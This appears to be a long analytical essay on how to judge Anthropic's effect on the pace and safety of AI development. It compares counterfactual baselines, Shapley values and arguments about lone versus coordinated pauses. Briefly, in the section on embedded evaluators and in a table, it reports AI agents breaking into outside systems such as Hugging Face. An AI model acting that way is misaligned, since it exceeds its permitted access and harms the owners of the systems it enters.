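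In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Kaplan's explanation to *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, the new policy offers a safety roadmap that Anthropic can change, risk reports every three to six months, and a chance for certain executives, the board and the company's trust to veto big advances. Mowshowitz calls this a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

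In the autumn, Anthropic became more cautious again. Amodei committed it to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, in November he postponed the first stage of training the company's next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional people to safety work. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

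### The founders leave AI

Suppose Amodei's group quits OpenAI at the end of 2020 and goes into biology, where he began his career. OpenAI still loses the people it really lost, so this no-entry baseline isolates the effect of starting a rival. It fits well with Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers through distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model.

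When Anthropic was first to reach some level of capability, a rival would probably have reached it a few months later. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But this assumes that rivals would have worked just as fast without Anthropic, and Zarkesh argues that pressure from Anthropic sped them up. The only guess in months is that nine months of Anthropic's existence brought AI forward by three to five months. It dates from 2023, before Anthropic had released any frontier models, so it can't include the pressure from them.

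The argument about distillation is weaker. Without Claude, Chinese developers could have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers. Amodei estimates that they are generally six to twelve months behind the American companies, so helping them catch up would bring a milestone forward only if it frightened those companies into going faster.

The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* concedes that Anthropic may not make AI arrive sooner, because several other organisations are racing anyway. Its author is more sceptical that Anthropic could get far enough ahead of more dangerous companies for its strategy to make sense. If rivals are always close behind, Anthropic has done little to speed up AI by being first, but it also can't gain much time for safety by then slowing down.

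For conduct, most of the defence rests on what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and they may have to copy its practices too if they want to hire the same people. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

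This plausibly works on recruiters, though the only evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. But if that impression led a rival to improve its safety testing, the improvement would still be real. We need to know whether rivals made sacrifices they wouldn't otherwise have made.

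The scaling policies are the usual example. In its own review, summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits its policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to develop similar frameworks, an idea that California and New York later wrote into law. The main evidence is again that the others came later. The embedded evaluators are a better example, because Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment so soon after Amodei announced it that coincidence is unlikely. OpenAI also had its own reasons to make such a promise after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so Anthropic may have determined the form of the promise more than whether OpenAI made one.

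Anthropic's influence on regulation has also been mixed. Another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses it of trying to weaken or kill strong safety bills in California and New York. In autumn 2026, somebody leaked a federal bill Anthropic had drafted that would have overridden parts of state law. The head of its federal affairs team answered that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the text, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still found the draft unacceptable. If Anthropic's lobbying helped defeat or weaken a law that would have bound every company, that also belongs in its conduct effect, with the opposite sign from the scaling policies.

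Defenders have their own version of this baseline. In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong objected that critics who say Anthropic accelerated AI often don't ask what would have happened otherwise, and that "nothing" isn't the realistic alternative. The commenter imagined a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier, and asked whether the companies would work as closely with Britain's AI Security Institute, whether anyone would have done as much research on deliberately flawed models or as many safety tests, and whether AI safety could expect hundreds of billions of dollars in funding.

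These are the right sort of questions, although the commenter didn't answer them and remained uncertain whether Anthropic had done good overall. The question about money is now easier to take seriously, since Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But that money belongs to the company, so safety research gains only what Anthropic or its shareholders choose to give it, and the same boom that made them rich has also paid for a great deal of capabilities work.

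### The founders stay at OpenAI

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the people who built GPT-3 and had one less competitor. Keeping them should have made OpenAI faster, while having one less competitor may have made it slower. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so Anthropic could have slowed AI down compared with this baseline. By leaving, the founders may have held OpenAI back for a year or two while they built up a new company.

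The record of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI suggests they could not have slowed it down from inside. Amodei was among those who most wanted to build GPT-3 quickly, and the leaders he worked for agreed with him. The founders' caution was mainly about when to release a model, and they had already lost that argument. Hao reports that Altman let dissenters believe they had a say until it was too late to change course.

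Imagining that Altman had listened to Anthropic's founders would be back-tracking, and would show what a more cautious OpenAI might have done, rather than what Anthropic did. If the dispute had still happened and the founders had stayed, they would have been a minority that had just lost an argument. They would still have done safety research and might have won some later arguments. But they couldn't have influenced OpenAI by competing with it for staff or by setting a policy of their own for it to match.

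This baseline appeals to people who think the number of competitors is the main danger. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the winner usually takes more care when there are fewer teams. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, it might have had a comfortable lead and so more room to slow down. It is doubtful that OpenAI would have used that room, since in 2020 it had a lead with GPT-3 and used it to launch a product.

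There was also a limit to how long the founders could have waited to leave OpenAI. If they had stayed until 2023 and then left over ChatGPT, they would have needed far more money to catch up, though investors would also have been far more willing to provide it. Anyone who claims they should have stayed therefore needs to say for how long, because leaving three years later might only have postponed Anthropic.

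### Another company takes its place

Amodei often relies on this baseline. Mowshowitz writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's January 2026 essay more or less ruled out stopping, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Kaplan used similar reasoning about the dropped pause commitment. If an equally able company was ready to step in, Anthropic's effect on speed is close to zero, and its effect on conduct is the difference between how careful it is and how careful the other company would have been.

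Whether anyone was ready to take Anthropic's place depends on the year. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody except OpenAI's backers would put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. This is good evidence that a second group like Anthropic would have been hard to find in 2021. After ChatGPT there were many candidates, and the dispute over Amazon's money was partly about how good they were. So a replacement would probably have started a year or two late and without Anthropic's experience of building GPT-3. That leaves a speed-up of some months around 2023, which has probably shrunk since, as the other companies caught up.

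Anthropic's defenders and critics sometimes apply the replacement baseline to only half of the comparison. Defenders say that somebody else would have built the models, but credit Anthropic with every safety practice it introduced, as if nobody else would have thought of testing for dangerous capabilities. The critic who called the founders "moderate accelerationists" does the reverse. He or she argues that language models would have come much later without them, but that any company in their place would have trained its models to behave safely because customers and regulators would have demanded it.

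Neither position is contradictory. Other developers might have found it hard to build GPT-3 and easy to make chatbots polite, or the other way round. But anyone who gives speed and conduct different replacement shares needs separate evidence for each. The critic has some, since Microsoft did restrain its Bing chatbot after users complained. A defender could answer that making chatbots polite is the easy part, and that customers would never have demanded a policy on bioweapons.

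The comparison also depends on how the replacement would have behaved, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is badly placed to judge that. If the company justifies its own speed by saying it can't trust anyone else to lead, it has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, above all Altman and OpenAI, because a more charitable view would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh thinks the same pressure acts on individual employees, who would otherwise have to accept that work they were proud of might have done harm, and admits to seeing the full extent of this bias only after leaving.

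This is a convincing reason to distrust Anthropic's estimate of its own conduct effect, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Zarkesh also points out that other companies have come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI recently published figures that companies usually guard closely, on how well its models predict text. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch that could help the industry agree on a pace. If OpenAI would have done this without Anthropic's influence, the world needed Anthropic less than Anthropic's staff believe. But Amodei could cite the same facts as proof that the race to the top is working. To tell which is right, we would want to know what OpenAI's staff were asking for before Anthropic did anything similar.

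### The same company without the worry

In this baseline, Amodei and his colleagues build Anthropic because they expect AI to be enormously powerful and profitable, and they don't worry about the danger. They presumably release the first Claude as soon as it works, in the middle of 2022. Suppose this starts the boom six months before ChatGPT did. Then, using the earlier figures for a boom that early, the real founders' worry delayed AI by about one to three months through the single decision to hold Claude back.

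That estimate is probably too high. ChatGPT succeeded partly because it was free, easy to use, and made by a company that people in the industry already watched. A small, unknown company with few chips might have released Claude to much less excitement.

Worrying about risk also made Anthropic faster in some ways. Amodei says many of his recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and Zarkesh joined out of belief in its mission. Several of its first investors cared about AI safety. A version of Anthropic that never talked about risk would have had to find other staff and other money. Employees who think their company is the safest also have an unusual reason to keep it in front, since they can tell themselves that falling behind would be bad for the world as well as for their shares. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting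 Anthropic fall behind. So we can't assume that Anthropic would have been faster if it had worried less about risk.

Defenders use this baseline when they compare Anthropic with an ordinary company, and some critics use it to argue that Anthropic's worry about safety has made no difference. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that people who care about safety almost always have to make the same decisions as people who don't, or they fall behind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets out the evidence on both sides from an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft bill.

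| Amodei's examples of costly choices | Calvin's examples to the contrary |
|---|---|
| Supporting California's transparency law, SB 53 | Circulating a bill that would override parts of state law |
| Delaying the release of the Mythos model | Dropping the commitment to pause |
| Very strict filtering against biological misuse | Telling Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a configuration problem |
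| A clash with the US Department of War | Deals for $500 billion of computing power |
| Supporting export controls, and refusing to sell to companies based in China | Having Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development tasks |

Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases something else forced Anthropic to make them. In the table, most of Amodei's examples are restrictions on who may use a model and for what, while several of Calvin's are about how fast Anthropic develops the next model. If these examples are representative, the founders' worry has affected Anthropic's conduct more than its speed.

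The delays support this reading. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public, and two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. Customers had to wait, but Anthropic's researchers had the model and could use it to build the next one. The training delay of November 2026 is different because it puts off development itself, but it will delay a milestone by the full six weeks only if no rival reaches it first.

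### How much speed good conduct can offset

A company that brings the milestone forward leaves less time for safety work, and one that behaves well makes that work more effective. To compare the two, we need to know how much risk a month of extra time would remove. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He gave no figure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 18 extra months would halve the risk. If good conduct cuts the risk by a fraction q, the acceleration that it can offset is:

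months offset = 18 × log₂(1 / (1 − q))

A 10 per cent cut in risk offsets 2.7 months of speed-up, and a 25 per cent cut offsets 7.5 months. For the invented laboratory, Lab L, we can calculate the cut it would need from its speed effects. The last column assumes that extra time is less useful, so halving the risk takes 60 months.

| Baseline | Speed effect of Lab L | Cut in risk needed (18 months) | Cut in risk needed (60 months) |
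|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | +12 months | 37% | 13% |
| Dispersal | +3 months | 11% | 3% |
| Replacement | +1 month | 4% | 1% |
| Different views | −3 months | None | None |

The cut in risk has to be measured against the same baseline as the effect on speed. On the replacement baseline, Lab L must make the world 4 per cent safer than its replacement would have. Safety measures that the replacement would also have taken don't count.

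As a plausible example, suppose that Lab L has a one in three chance of building the first dangerous system, that all labs would otherwise be equally risky, and that Lab L's care halves the danger from its own system. If nobody copies it, overall risk falls by a sixth, which offsets 4.7 months of acceleration. If rivals copy it well enough to get a quarter of the same improvement, overall risk falls by a quarter, which offsets 7.5 months. The race to the top therefore offsets about 2.7 additional months in this example.

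Now suppose that Lab L must lead the industry before anyone will copy it. Amodei admits that there is a real tension here, because the race to the top works better for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field. If leading brings the milestone forward by three months more than following would, Lab L loses three months and gains the equivalent of only 2.7. This example illustrates Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic leads others into two races at once, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if the top is still woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can run the race to the top from second place, though less powerfully. In this example, a follower that got others to copy it even partly, without speeding up the field, would do better than the leader.

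EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that Zarkesh also doubts that setting an example has much effect on companies that don't trust or talk to one another. If so, Anthropic's hostility to OpenAI reduces the copying that its strategy depends on. Altman's promise about evaluators suggests that rivals can copy each other without liking each other much, at least when the public is watching. An agreement to slow down would need more trust, because each company would have to rely on the others to keep to it when the rules were unclear.

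The value of a month also depends on when it falls. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, Anthropic did little harm if it mainly sped up AI before 2024. But Amodei also says that today's models can teach alignment researchers a great deal, and that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its successors. If so, the months that matter most are the ones Anthropic is using up now, with Claude leading a quarter of its development work. By his own reckoning, Anthropic needs much more good conduct to justify its present speed than it did to justify its early speed.

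By the same reasoning, his training delay is more valuable. If the whole field reached the milestone six weeks later, and an 18-month delay would halve the risk, the six weeks would remove about 6 per cent of the risk. If a rival reached the milestone on time, the extra weeks would help only with the safety of Anthropic's own model.

### What an agreed baseline would leave in dispute

Even if Amodei, Zarkesh and the forum's critics all accepted the no-entry baseline and agreed that Anthropic had brought the milestone forward by six months, they would still disagree about Anthropic.

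People who judge Anthropic disagree about how hard alignment is. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* attributes several working assumptions to the company, including that aligning AI much more capable than people is probably not very difficult, and that quick experiments solve research problems better than trying to think far ahead. The critic who wrote about "moderate accelerationists" thinks that nobody can keep such systems under control for long, whatever methods they use. If so, careful laboratories are as dangerous as careless ones, q is zero, and good conduct can't offset even a week of acceleration. If the problem were so easy that any company would solve it, q would also be close to zero. Anthropic's care is worth most if the problem is difficult but its methods can solve it. Mowshowitz describes roughly these conditions as the ones under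 which the company looks great.

China is another source of disagreement. Amodei regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's hawkishness towards China and its own competitors has made national and international cooperation harder. If a deal with China was possible and Anthropic helped to prevent it, the effect could outweigh that of everything else Anthropic has done, but if no deal was ever possible, the hawkishness did very little harm. Evidence about the Chinese government would do more to settle this than further detail about Anthropic.

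People also read the broken commitments differently. A second critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the company's governance is too weak to hold its leaders to their word when keeping it would hurt the company, so employees should treat Anthropic as a normal company racing to build AI. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. Either view can explain most of the record so far. They differ on what Anthropic will do when caution would delay it by much more than six weeks, and the estimate of q depends heavily on the answer.

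Some people don't judge Anthropic by comparing it with a baseline. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. It responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who objects to campaigns that tell safety-minded companies to stop even if their rivals don't, because this hurts the chances of survival if the race continues anyway. Someone who holds the stricter view could accept that Anthropic had made AI safer on every baseline and still think that its founders should have worked in another field, such as biology.

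## When no single organisation makes a difference

A comparison that removes one organisation at a time can show no effect from any of them, even if together they brought a milestone forward by years. Suppose Lab L has two equally capable fictional rivals, Lab M and Lab N. Any one of the three is enough for the milestone to arrive in month 120. If none of them existed, slower developers would reach it in month 150.

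| Laboratories removed | Milestone arrives | Speed effect of those removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab L | Month 120 | 0 |
| Labs L and M | Month 120 | 0 |
| Labs L, M and N | Month 150 | +30 months |

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Several causes are each sufficient for an outcome, so removing any one of them doesn't change it. Each of the three laboratories can truthfully say that the milestone would have come in the same month without it, because the other two would still have reached it. But if all three had been absent, the milestone would have come later, because nobody else was ready to take their place.

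Real laboratories are rarely such exact substitutes. Closing any one of three might delay AI by one month, closing two by five months, and closing all three by 30 months. The three separate effects would then add up to three months, a tenth of the laboratories' combined effect.

### Parfit's gunmen

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of them, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit thought that both people still act wrongly because their acts together kill him, and that it is a mistake to count only the effects of each act by itself.

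Parfit defined the set as the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which leaves out bystanders. In the invented case, the group is all three laboratories, since any two of them could close without changing the date. A fourth laboratory on course for month 160 would not be in the group.

So "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse, but it doesn't follow that Lab L should close. The gunmen do nobody any good by shooting, whereas Lab L might make its rivals more careful by staying open. If it closed, it would lose that influence without delaying the milestone.

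Parfit also warned against ignoring very small chances of large effects, and very small effects on large numbers of people, even if those effects are too small for anyone to notice. A thousand engineers who each bring the milestone forward by two hours bring it forward by 83 days in total, though each may feel that their two hours can't matter.

### Dividing the credit

If three laboratories together bring the milestone forward by 30 months, it is tempting to give each of them ten. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953, is a systematic way to do this. Imagine that the laboratories open one at a time, and credit each with the change that its opening makes. Then average over every possible order. Whichever laboratory opens first moves the milestone from month 150 to month 120, and the others add nothing. There are six possible orders, and Lab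 L comes first in two of them:

Shapley value of Lab L = (30 + 30 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 10 months

In *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that people who try to do good should use Shapley values instead of simple counterfactual impact. Simple counterfactuals can count the same benefit several times, as with Lab L's two founders. They can also leave a benefit out entirely. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so removing either one changes little, and neither gets any credit. Shapley values always add up to the total, give equal shares to interchangeable contributors, and give nothing to those who never add anything.

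But the shares depend on which contributors we include. Suppose all three laboratories need chips from one manufacturer, and we add it to the list. The manufacturer makes the difference whenever at least one laboratory comes before it in the order, which happens three times out of four, so its share is 22.5 months. The laboratories split the other 7.5 months, and Lab L's share falls from 10 months to 2.5, although nothing about Lab L has changed. Readers therefore need the list of contributors to interpret a Shapley value, just as they need the baseline to interpret a speed effect.

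A more serious objection is that people can't decide what to do from their share of the credit. Parfit had made a similar point about dividing a total equally. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could let a fifth person take your place and save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. Your share of the miners would be 25 lives, which is more than ten. But ten more people live if you go elsewhere, 110 instead of 100.

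Lab L's managers could make the same mistake. Suppose they think their safety work is worth as much as five months of delay. Their share of the speed-up is ten months, so they seem to do more harm than good. But if they close and the others carry on, the world loses their safety work and the milestone still arrives in month 120.

The error can also go the other way. Lab L's two founders together brought the milestone forward by nine months, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5 months. A founder who expected the lab to do as much good as a six-month delay would might therefore go ahead, even though refusing would have prevented the whole nine-month speed-up.

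Shapley values work better as a rule that all the laboratories follow. If each of the three considers only what its own closing would change, all three stay open. If each uses its Shapley shares, counting ten months against itself and five in its favour, all three close, which delays the milestone by 30 months but loses safety work worth 15 months. The shares could therefore be a sensible basis for an agreement among the laboratories, or for a tax on them. For a laboratory that has to decide alone, the right choice depends on how the others will respond.

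### "If we stop, others continue"

In June 2026, Anthropic made the usual argument against stopping alone. In *When AI builds itself*, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. But they thought a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation they wanted, Quartz reported. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. They wrote that this would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and anyone who carried on in secret could inherit the lead.

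This is correct in the invented case, where nothing changes if one laboratory stops, and the world gains 30 months if all three stop. But the argument against stopping alone relies on an unstated baseline in which Anthropic stops and its rivals don't change their behaviour.

There are good reasons to expect rivals to carry on. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. However, Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI's written policy therefore makes its conduct depend on what others do, at least when they are careless.

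Amodei also assumes that rivals respond to Anthropic. His "race to the top", as Mowshowitz describes it, relies on market-like forces to spread responsible practices through the industry. It is hard to argue both that rivals copy Anthropic's good practices and that they would ignore its decision to stop, unless they copy only practices that require little sacrifice. A company can add a new safety test without giving up much, but it could lose its position by pausing. In that case, we can't expect the race to the top to spread other precautions that require large sacrifices.

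Instead of assuming that rivals will or won't respond, we can put in a chance. For Lab L:

expected delay = 30 months × chance that one rival also stops × chance that the last one stops once two have

If the chances are 0.2 and 0.5, Lab L's decision to stop delays the milestone by an expected three months. Under the fixed baseline, the first chance is zero, so the expected delay is also zero. If the first chance is 0.02, the expected delay is about nine days, which Parfit would still want us to count. The formula leaves out the possibility that rivals speed up when Lab L stops. There is little real-world evidence on whether they would, because the pauses of summer 2026 were too short to show much.

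### What a lone pause might change

After Anthropic published its argument, a participant in an online discussion proposed that it stop developing more capable models for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders verify this. The participant thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to follow, because the heads of both had said they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might not follow, but could hardly catch up in three months. The participant thought governments might also react, and said that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute.

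Others in the discussion weren't persuaded. One replied that Mythos had posed a specific danger that outsiders could understand, and that a pause over vaguer fears, followed by a restart without much progress, would send a weaker signal. Another thought that a company could pause alone only once, with little chance of setting off a global pause, and that Anthropic would do more to bring one about by staying among the leading companies, where governments listen to it. A third expected a lone pause to work better later, when more researchers at more laboratories were worried.

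These replies are more useful than the bare claim that others would continue, because they compare two ways of getting everyone to stop. But the case for waiting needs a limit, because a company can always say that its influence will be greater next year, and by then the milestone may have arrived.

A pause that nobody can see would also have little effect on anyone else. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders knew of Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 only from Anthropic, which supplied both the original date and the new one. The proposed three-month pause with outside verification would avoid this problem.

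The reason for a pause also matters. A short story, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, imagines that Anthropic stops because its safety methods no longer work on its newest model. Shares in AI companies fall, a few more members of Congress back a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, and China calls for international cooperation. Some of Anthropic's staff apply for jobs at OpenAI, whose chief executive publicly invites them. None of this is evidence, and a commenter called it wish-fulfilment. The commenter argued that Anthropic would really stop only if it had found something specific and frightening, which it would expect to frighten other specialists too. Rivals might then stop because of the discovery rather than the pause. Measuring the effect of the pause alone requires a comparison with a world where Anthropic publishes the same discovery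 but keeps training.

The claim that a lone pause would only change who leads also assumes that it matters who leads. The participant who proposed the three-month pause doubted this, because alignment may be so easy that any leader would solve it with the help of AI, or so hard that none would. In either case the outcome would be the same whoever led, so Anthropic could give up its lead without making AI less safe. But alignment may also fall between these extremes, where Anthropic's care would make the most difference.

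### One laboratory, then the next

In another online debate, in spring 2026, a participant imagined two forced takeovers. The participant didn't think human extinction would become less likely if OpenAI took over Anthropic, partly because the remaining companies would still race. But they thought it would become less likely if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both, largely because there would be much less racing. This follows the same pattern as the invented case, in which removing one laboratory does nothing and removing more does a lot.

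One participant objected that this argument ignores what could happen after the first removal. To end a race among three companies, two have to drop out. If one has already gone, only one more has to, so removing the first has value even if it changes nothing at the time. The objector compared the argument to that of a capabilities researcher who stays in the job because an identical researcher would otherwise take it. Another participant added that with two companies in the race instead of three, each has more reason to invest in safety because it is more likely to win, and the two can reach an agreement more easily.

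The replies were about what happens to the missing company's strength. One participant thought it easier to get rid of a hundred companies with one employee each than one company with a hundred. Another compared the companies to snowballs that roll down a hill and slow each other by colliding, so stopping one may let another grow too large to stop.

Whether removing Lab L helps the next removal depends on where its staff and chips go. If they all go to Labs M and N, those rivals become larger and perhaps faster. The rivals gain much less if Lab L keeps its staff and moves them to safety work. The argument that one removal helps the next therefore fits a pause better than a closure or a takeover.

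The largest estimate of a joint effect came from a participant in the debate about o1. They thought it plausible that AGI would be delayed by five to ten years if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, so getting any one of them to stop would be significant as a step towards stopping all three. They saw no strong evidence that anyone else was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively. In their view, other companies were following the leaders, working on dead ends or only pretending to compete.

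A rough calculation gives the slowdown that the guess requires. In the spring debate, one estimate put xAI three months behind the leaders and another put it seven months behind. Suppose the leaders would reach AGI in month 36 and the next company, seven months behind, would reach it in month 43 at its present pace. For the leaders' stop to delay AGI by five years, to month 96, that company would have to work at about 45 per cent of its present pace. For a ten-year delay, it would have to work at about 28 per cent.

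A fall of that size is possible if followers mostly copy the leaders' methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models, but it is less likely if followers can buy the leaders' unused chips and hire their staff. If followers keep up their present pace, the delay is only seven months. The guess therefore depends on how much followers rely on the leaders. The participant's main evidence was that rivals invested heavily in reasoning models only after o1.

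### The argument over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander argues against stopping alone in *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026 (Alexander, 2026). He starts from two kinds of plan, which he adapts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. In Plan C, which is for a world that fails to agree on a global pause, the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allows. They "burn the lead" by using their most advanced models for alignment research. Just before the others catch up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous, but thinks it is hard to find a better plan if there is no global pause in time.

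He uses "SURA" for the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. It applies to countries, companies and their employees, who on this view should quit even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. He supports working for Plan A, which he says the AI safety community has always done to some degree. He objects to giving up the chance of carrying out Plan C well in return for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of Plan A.

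Suppose Labs L and M take alignment seriously and are six months ahead of Lab N, which doesn't. Under Plan C, L and M work together on safety for six months and release their system just before Lab N releases its own. If L and M instead stopped for good and Lab N carried on, Lab N would build the first superintelligence six months later than L and M could have, and without their safety work. Alexander is worried about the second outcome.

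Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days later. He agreed that it makes sense to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and called this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepted that Plan C would be lost if every careful company and employee stopped. But he doubted that smaller steps would have this effect, since one researcher who quits and raises the alarm takes very little from Plan C and may help both plans. He thought reasonable versions of SURA probably help even Plan C on balance.

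Where a step does help one plan and harm the other, Mowshowitz wants to "talk price". With invented figures, suppose that Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 95 per cent chance of success if it does, and that Plan C is what happens otherwise. A public campaign lowers Plan C's chance of success by five percentage points. To break even, it has to raise the chance of getting Plan A by:

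(chance of no Plan A × loss to Plan C) ÷ (success of Plan A − reduced success of Plan C)

If Plan C would otherwise succeed 70 per cent of the time, the campaign needs a gain of (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.65), or 15 percentage points. If Plan C would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, it needs about six points. So people who agree about politics may still disagree about SURA because they disagree about alignment. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to twelve months to produce a solution to alignment. Mowshowitz thought the companies would probably carry out Plan C badly, though he didn't think it was certain to fail.

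The lead may also be too short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use up. If so, Anthropic can't carry out Plan C alone, any more than it can produce a global pause alone. It would need an agreement with the other leading companies, because only their joint lead over the rest could be long enough. So Alexander's plan also depends on what several companies do together.

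Mowshowitz was harshest about a comparison between working at a leading laboratory and using its products. He completely rejected it as the argument that doing something evil is fine because someone else would otherwise do it. Parfit's treatment of small effects partly supports each side, because a customer's contribution counts however small it is, but an engineer who helps build the next model probably contributes far more than a subscriber.

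### Stopping on condition

Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher whom Cottier interviewed about GPT-3, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops capabilities research, on terms it defines, and resumes training if nobody follows. During the pause, it keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and to improving its products. If rivals ignore the pause, the company has lost some time but still has the people it would need for Plan C.

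Irving also denied that it is strictly easier to persuade companies to make a conditional promise, such as "we will stop if you do", than to persuade them to stop. A company that makes such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do. Under his own plan, a company has to make a similar judgement about whether its rivals have followed, but only after it has stopped and given them something definite to respond to.

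Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because every group in the race can tell itself that it is the good one and has to get there first. He also thinks that AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area used to look for agreements that nearly everyone could accept, but now think in terms of small coalitions.

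According to Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander answered that he wanted such terms too. His first choice was a pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree. The dispute is therefore mainly about what to do after people have tried and failed to reach an agreement. Buterin's test doesn't help much with that, because it is about what would happen if everyone cooperated.

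The test also can't distinguish between two rules for the invented laboratories. If all three follow "stop", the milestone comes in month 150. If all three follow "stop if the others do", it can also come in month 150, and a laboratory with careless rivals doesn't give up its position for nothing. But if each laboratory waits for the others, none stops, even though all three have obeyed the rule. Tech Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's pledge in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Irving's company avoids this problem by stopping first, but it accepts whatever it loses before it resumes.

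### Who controls the others

A single-actor baseline is right for someone who controls only their own decision. When Lab L's board considers stopping, it should compare the world where the lab stops with the world where it doesn't, including every reaction it can foresee from rivals, staff and governments. It shouldn't credit the lab with the 30 months that all three laboratories could gain unless it has reason to think the others would follow.

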